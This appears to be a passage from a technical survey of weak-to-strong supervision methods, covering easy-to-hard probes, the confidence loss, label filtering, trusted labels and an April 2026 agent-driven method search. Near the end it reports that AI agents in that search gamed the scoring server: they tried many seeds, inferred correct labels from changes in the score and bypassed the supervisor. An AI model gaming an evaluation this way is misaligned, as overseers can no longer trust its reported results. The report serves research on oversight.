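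In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger jump. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to quite different tasks. Here the student's size did seem to matter. On detecting malicious computer commands, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

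They also tested what happens when a task is beyond the model's ability. They mixed solutions to grade-school maths problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the value judgements. Several methods separated right from wrong solutions fairly well, with an AUC above 0.8. But every method that had no labels for the target task, including the easy-to-hard probe, was nearly as confident about the value judgements as about the maths solutions. The maths solutions accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both.

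A political value judgement differs from a hard question whose answer the model doesn't know. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and they didn't test any finetuned students. Even so, the result suggests that a student's confidence may not show where its training on easy items stops being useful.

Easy items can also fail to teach a student what to ignore. When Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on whether public statements were factually correct, nearly all of them, including the easy-to-hard probe, tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. A probe trained on number comparisons has no chance to learn that political leaning is irrelevant to truth. Similarly, if the easy items contain no persuasive wrong answers, training on them does little to teach a student to reject such answers on hard items.

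### Knowing which items are easy

To leave out the hard items, the supervisor must know which ones are easy for it. The experiments above avoided this problem by sorting items by ratings, school grades, official levels or models' results, and labelling them with answer keys. A person's own sense of difficulty is less reliable. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study overlooked wrong answers even on questions they would have considered easy.

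Leaving in a few hard items by mistake can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the reversed supervisor from the earlier example labels 700 easy and 300 hard items, and gets 5% of the easy items and 71.7% of the hard ones wrong. If it recognizes and leaves out 80% of the hard items, 60 remain. The training set then has 35 wrong labels on easy items and about 43 on hard ones, so about 90% of its 760 labels are correct, up from 75%. But most of the remaining hard items still have the wrong label, so a student that can tell hard items from easy ones would still learn the wrong rule for the hard ones.

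The supervisor is also most likely to notice the less harmful mistakes. People who are guessing usually know it and can skip the item, but people with a misconception may think the item is easy, so they keep it and label it wrong. Filtering by the supervisor's confidence has the same weakness. A measure from another source, such as expert ratings or tests with known answers, could catch some of these items if the people who produced it do not share the misconception.

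Even with perfect sorting, someone has to check that the student's training carries over to items the supervisor cannot judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about training AI systems on easier substitutes for research tasks that people cannot judge well. Developers can rely on the substitute only if success on it predicts success on the real task, and confirming this requires a better way to evaluate the real task. Testing the student on items of medium difficulty is not enough. In the chess experiments, models trained on easy puzzles often beat the baseline on puzzles rated 1500, and only a test on much harder puzzles showed that the benefit was gone.

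## Methods that correct or discount weak labels

An experimenter can keep hard items, instead of leaving them out, and try to limit the damage from wrong labels. Remedies for random noise may not be enough. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained models on a small model's labels using a loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels, and found no improvement over ordinary training. Other methods need some evidence about which labels are wrong. This evidence can come from the student's own predictions, the supervisor's confidence, or a few labels known to be correct.

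### The confidence loss

The confidence loss, the extra training term behind the 2023 rise in PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer. For a yes-or-no item,

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

- f is the student's probability of "yes".
- w is the supervisor's probability of "yes".
- h is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
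- α is the weight on the student's own answer.
- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when f equals the target.

This is the same as training the student on a single target, (1 − α)w + αh. Over the first 20% of training, the researchers raised α steadily from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and α is 0.75. If the supervisor wrongly leans towards "no" (w = 0.2) and the student leans towards "yes" (f = 0.6, so h = 1), the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, and training makes the student more confident in the right answer. If instead the supervisor is right (w = 0.8) and the student leans towards "no" (f = 0.4, so h = 0), the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.20, and training makes the student more confident in the wrong answer. The formula treats both cases the same way because it has no term for which model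 is right.

With α at 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 when h is 1 and at most 0.25 when h is 0. The supervisor's label on an item can no longer move the target to the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's answer, although labels on other items may still change that answer. α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, so the supervisor's labels have the most influence before then.

The method therefore assumes that the student reaches the right answer on hard items before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. This often holds for small-model errors, which students tend to learn late, but students learned errors on the longest questions much sooner. If human mistakes on hard items are as easy to learn as those, the student could adopt them early, and the confidence loss would reinforce them.

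The method also relies on an assumption about how common each answer is. The researchers rounded f to 1 for exactly half of each batch of items because half of the correct answers in their datasets were "yes". For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor accepts 80% of an AI system's answers when only 20% are correct, as in the earlier example, this rule would set h to 1 for 80% of items. At least 60% of items would then get the wrong h, even if the student ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

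The confidence loss reduced copying of small-model errors in 2023. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using the correct answers instead of the supervisor's labels to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. With smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) also found no benefit with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student. Its batches had only eight items, which makes the half-and-half rule cruder, so the result may not apply to larger batches.

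### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

One simple method is to train the student only on the labels the supervisor is most confident in. OpenAI's researchers kept the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when the supervisor's labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

The 1/(2p − 1)² rule for random errors may explain why. A thousand labels with 60% accuracy carry about as much information as 40 correct ones. Keeping only the most confident hundred helps slightly if those are 85% accurate, because they are equivalent to 49 correct labels. But if all thousand are 75% accurate, they are equivalent to 250 correct labels, and filtering loses information even if the hundred it keeps are 95% accurate, since those are equivalent to only 81.

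Filtering also changes which questions the student sees. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this on maths problems. They had a small model answer each problem ten times, took the most common answer as the label, and used its share of the ten answers as the confidence. Stricter filters gave more accurate labels, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Students at first improved as the filter became stricter, then got worse.

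Shi and colleagues added a second stage to recover the hard problems. They finetuned the large model on the filtered labels, had it answer each discarded problem ten times, and kept the answers it gave consistently. They then trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets.

| Student and test | Plain finetuning | After filtering | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, grade-school problems | 75.2% (PGR 0.07) | 80.3% (0.99) | 81.5% (1.21) |
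| DeepSeek 67B, grade-school problems | 62.4% (0.51) | 71.1% (0.83) | 72.9% (0.90) |
| DeepSeek 67B, competition problems | 16.8% (0.66) | 21.2% (1.20) | 21.8% (1.27) |

The table omits Llama 3 on competition problems because the published accuracies and PGRs for that test are inconsistent. In the first row, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only about 5.6 points, so a gain of 5.1 points raises the PGR by 0.91. A PGR above 1 means the ceiling was not a true upper limit. Models may learn more from another model's worked solutions than from the dataset's reference solutions.

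Most of the improvement came from filtering. Recovering the discarded problems added 1.2 to 1.8 points on the grade-school test and 0.6 points on the competition test, which is three of its 500 problems. With Llama 3 on grade-school problems, adding all the student's new answers without the second filter, which checks their consistency, never helped and usually lowered accuracy.

Both filters rely on consistent answers usually being right. This is plausible for maths problems with numerical answers, because failed attempts often end in different numbers, but less safe for yes-or-no labels, where there is only one wrong answer. Suppose a filter keeps an item when at least eight of ten independent answers agree. It removes 89% of items on which the supervisor guesses. But it keeps 38% of items on which each answer has a 70% chance of being right, and also 38% of items on which each has a 70%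 chance of being wrong, where nearly all the labels it keeps are wrong. Checking consistency can therefore identify a human supervisor's guesses on hard items, but not shared misconceptions.

The second stage can repeat the problem. If the student has learned a misconception from the filtered labels, it may give consistent but wrong answers to the discarded items, and those answers will also pass the filter.

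### Adding a few trusted labels

Mallen and Belrose tested how to split a budget between correct labels and cheaper labels from a small model. They set hypothetical prices of one dollar per correct label and ten cents per small-model label. They finetuned the student on the small model's labels first, then on the correct ones. The table gives the best mixture they found at each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no language tasks.

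| Budget | Student accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget was very small, the student did best with only weak labels, because it could not learn the task from a handful of correct ones. It did best with a mix of the two at intermediate budgets and with only correct labels at large ones. A $257 budget buys about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones when 90% of the labels are weak.

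Larger students needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions from MMLU, a few hundred correct labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but not reliably for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on as few as ten correct labels. This is encouraging for supervising strong models, although Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's finetuning service or the model's earlier training may have made the task unusually easy.

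They also tried choosing which items to label correctly. After training the student on weak labels, they bought correct labels for the items on which its probability was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. It made no difference at the other budgets. This method would also miss errors that the student had learned with confidence, because its probability on those items would not be close to 50%.

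These experiments assume that correct labels are equally easy to obtain for every item. When people err on hard items, labeling those items correctly may require an expert, a long investigation or a tool that does not exist. If the 135 correct labels cover only items that people can judge, they may improve the student's accuracy on easy items without correcting any mistakes on hard ones.

### What correct labels reveal

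Correct labels can also show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help at all. For the linear students in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the student's improvement over its supervisor in average squared error is

gain = average of g² − average of s² − 2 × average of yq

where g is the supervisor's label, s the trained student's answer, y the correct value, and q = g − s the part of the label that the student did not learn. Unlabelled items are enough to calculate the first two averages, but the third requires correct values.

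The paper compares two situations with identical items, labels and students. The first two averages are 6 and 5 in both situations, but the third is 1 in one and −1 in the other. The gain is therefore 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 in the first situation and 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 in the second. In this example, correct labels for 25 randomly chosen items would typically be enough to estimate the gain to within about 0.2, and so to tell the two situations apart.

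Choosing between supervisors can take far fewer correct labels than training the student from scratch. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the supervisors imperfectly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. This bound does not depend on how many features the student has.

A random sample of correctly labeled items can still miss a rare kind of hard item. If that kind makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 135 items has about a 26% chance of containing none. The supervisor's errors on those items could then go unnoticed, even if the sample gives a good estimate of the student's average gain. Sampling more items from groups likely to be hard reduces this risk, provided someone can label them correctly.

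### The April 2026 search for better methods

The largest reported gain comes from experiments in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. The test combined items similar to the training data with items from two other datasets.

The best of the four human-tuned methods reached a PGR of 0.23. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, running their own experiments, sharing findings on a forum and submitting predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of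 combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' other methods. For each method, the last column of the table lists a kind of human error that could defeat it.

| How the method treats weak labels | PGR | Error that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a true-or-false direction in the student's features and favours labels that agree with it | 0.93 | A mistake that supervisor and student share |
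| Estimates an error rate for each item and corrects the label | 0.78 | A mistake that supervisor and student share |
| Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's features and the labels of similar items | 0.75 | A mistake that affects a whole group of similar items |
| Trains on the most confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 | A confident mistake |
| Softens labels that the student learns little from | 0.62 | A mistake that is easy to learn |

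The first method also rewards the student for being confident and for preferring the same answer when the two are shown in the opposite order. These checks need no labels, but they miss some systematic errors, such as always preferring the longer answer.

The third and fifth methods treat predictable labels as good, so they could keep systematic errors on hard items and discount correct labels that do not fit the pattern.

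The agents had information that a real overseer would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and every score depended on the correct test answers. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in the PGR to work out the correct label. The agents also bypassed the supervisor on other tasks. In maths, one had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, and in coding, agents ran the programs against tests.

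*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Even without cheating, choosing among many methods by their test scores tends to make the winner look better than it is. On new datasets, which give a fairer test, the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding with its settings retuned but its design unchanged. The coding score was about twice the human-tuned result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding, where the student's own initial answers were much less reliable.

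### Estimating an error rate for each item

The method with a PGR of 0.78 comes closest to modelling difficulty-dependent error directly. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each item, then combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction.

The method first prompts the untrained student to choose the better answer, using several prompt wordings and both answer orders. Averaging the student's preferences gives an initial probability for each answer. The method then predicts the supervisor's error rate on the item from the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the supervisor and student agree. It fits this prediction by finding the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the initial probabilities.

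Bayes' rule then gives a corrected label. Suppose the student initially gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. Let e be the estimated chance that the supervisor is wrong on this item, whichever answer is better. The supervisor chooses B with probability e if A is better and 1 − e if B is better, so

P(A is better) = 0.7e / (0.7e + 0.3(1 − e))

| Estimated error rate on this item | P(A is better) after the supervisor chooses B | Corrected label |
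|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21 | B |
| 45% | 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.165) = 0.66 | A |
| 70% | 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84 | A |

On the first item, the supervisor is reliable enough that its label outweighs the student's prediction. On the second, the supervisor's label is close to a guess, so the student's prediction outweighs it. On the third, a reversed item, the supervisor's choice of B is evidence for A. The student trains on these probabilities, its new predictions replace its initial ones, and the method repeats the estimate and the training. It runs two such rounds.

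This could work well for human errors on hard items if the estimated error rates were right, but without correct answers the estimates depend on the student's predictions. Consider a group of similar items on which the student gives A an 80% chance of being the better answer and the supervisor chooses A 74% of the time. If A really is better on 80% of them, the error rate that fits the labels is 10%, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If A is better on only 20%, perhaps because A is more persuasive and misleads both student and supervisor, the error rate is 90%, because 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so the method would estimate 10% in both and reinforce the shared mistake in the second.

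The method therefore works only if, before training, the student is right more often than wrong on the hard items, or at least does not share the supervisor's mistakes. A half-billion-parameter model and a four-billion-parameter model may differ enough to meet this condition. A model trained on a lot of human writing may share more of people's misconceptions. Checking the student against a few correct labels on hard items could show which case applies.

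### Transfer to a production model

Wen and colleagues tested this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences for helpful answers and Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. Neither account includes a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

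Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the student's initial predictions, which were too close to 50% to correct many labels. For example, if the student gives A a 52% chance and the supervisor, with an estimated error rate of 30%, chooses B, Bayes' rule gives A a 32% chance, and the label stays B. They suspect that better prompting could have produced more confident predictions, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first.

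The 0.97 result shows that a student trained on a small model's labels can recover nearly all of the gap on one task, at least when the people or agents designing the method can check their progress against correct answers. It is weak evidence about human error, because the agents tuned their methods to one small model's mistakes and never trained a student on labels from people.

The coding data also leaves out one way human supervision could fail. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so a model could not predict the label from difficulty alone. The supervisor who accepts 80% of answers regardless of quality would therefore be 50% accurate at every level, instead of falling below 50% on hard problems.
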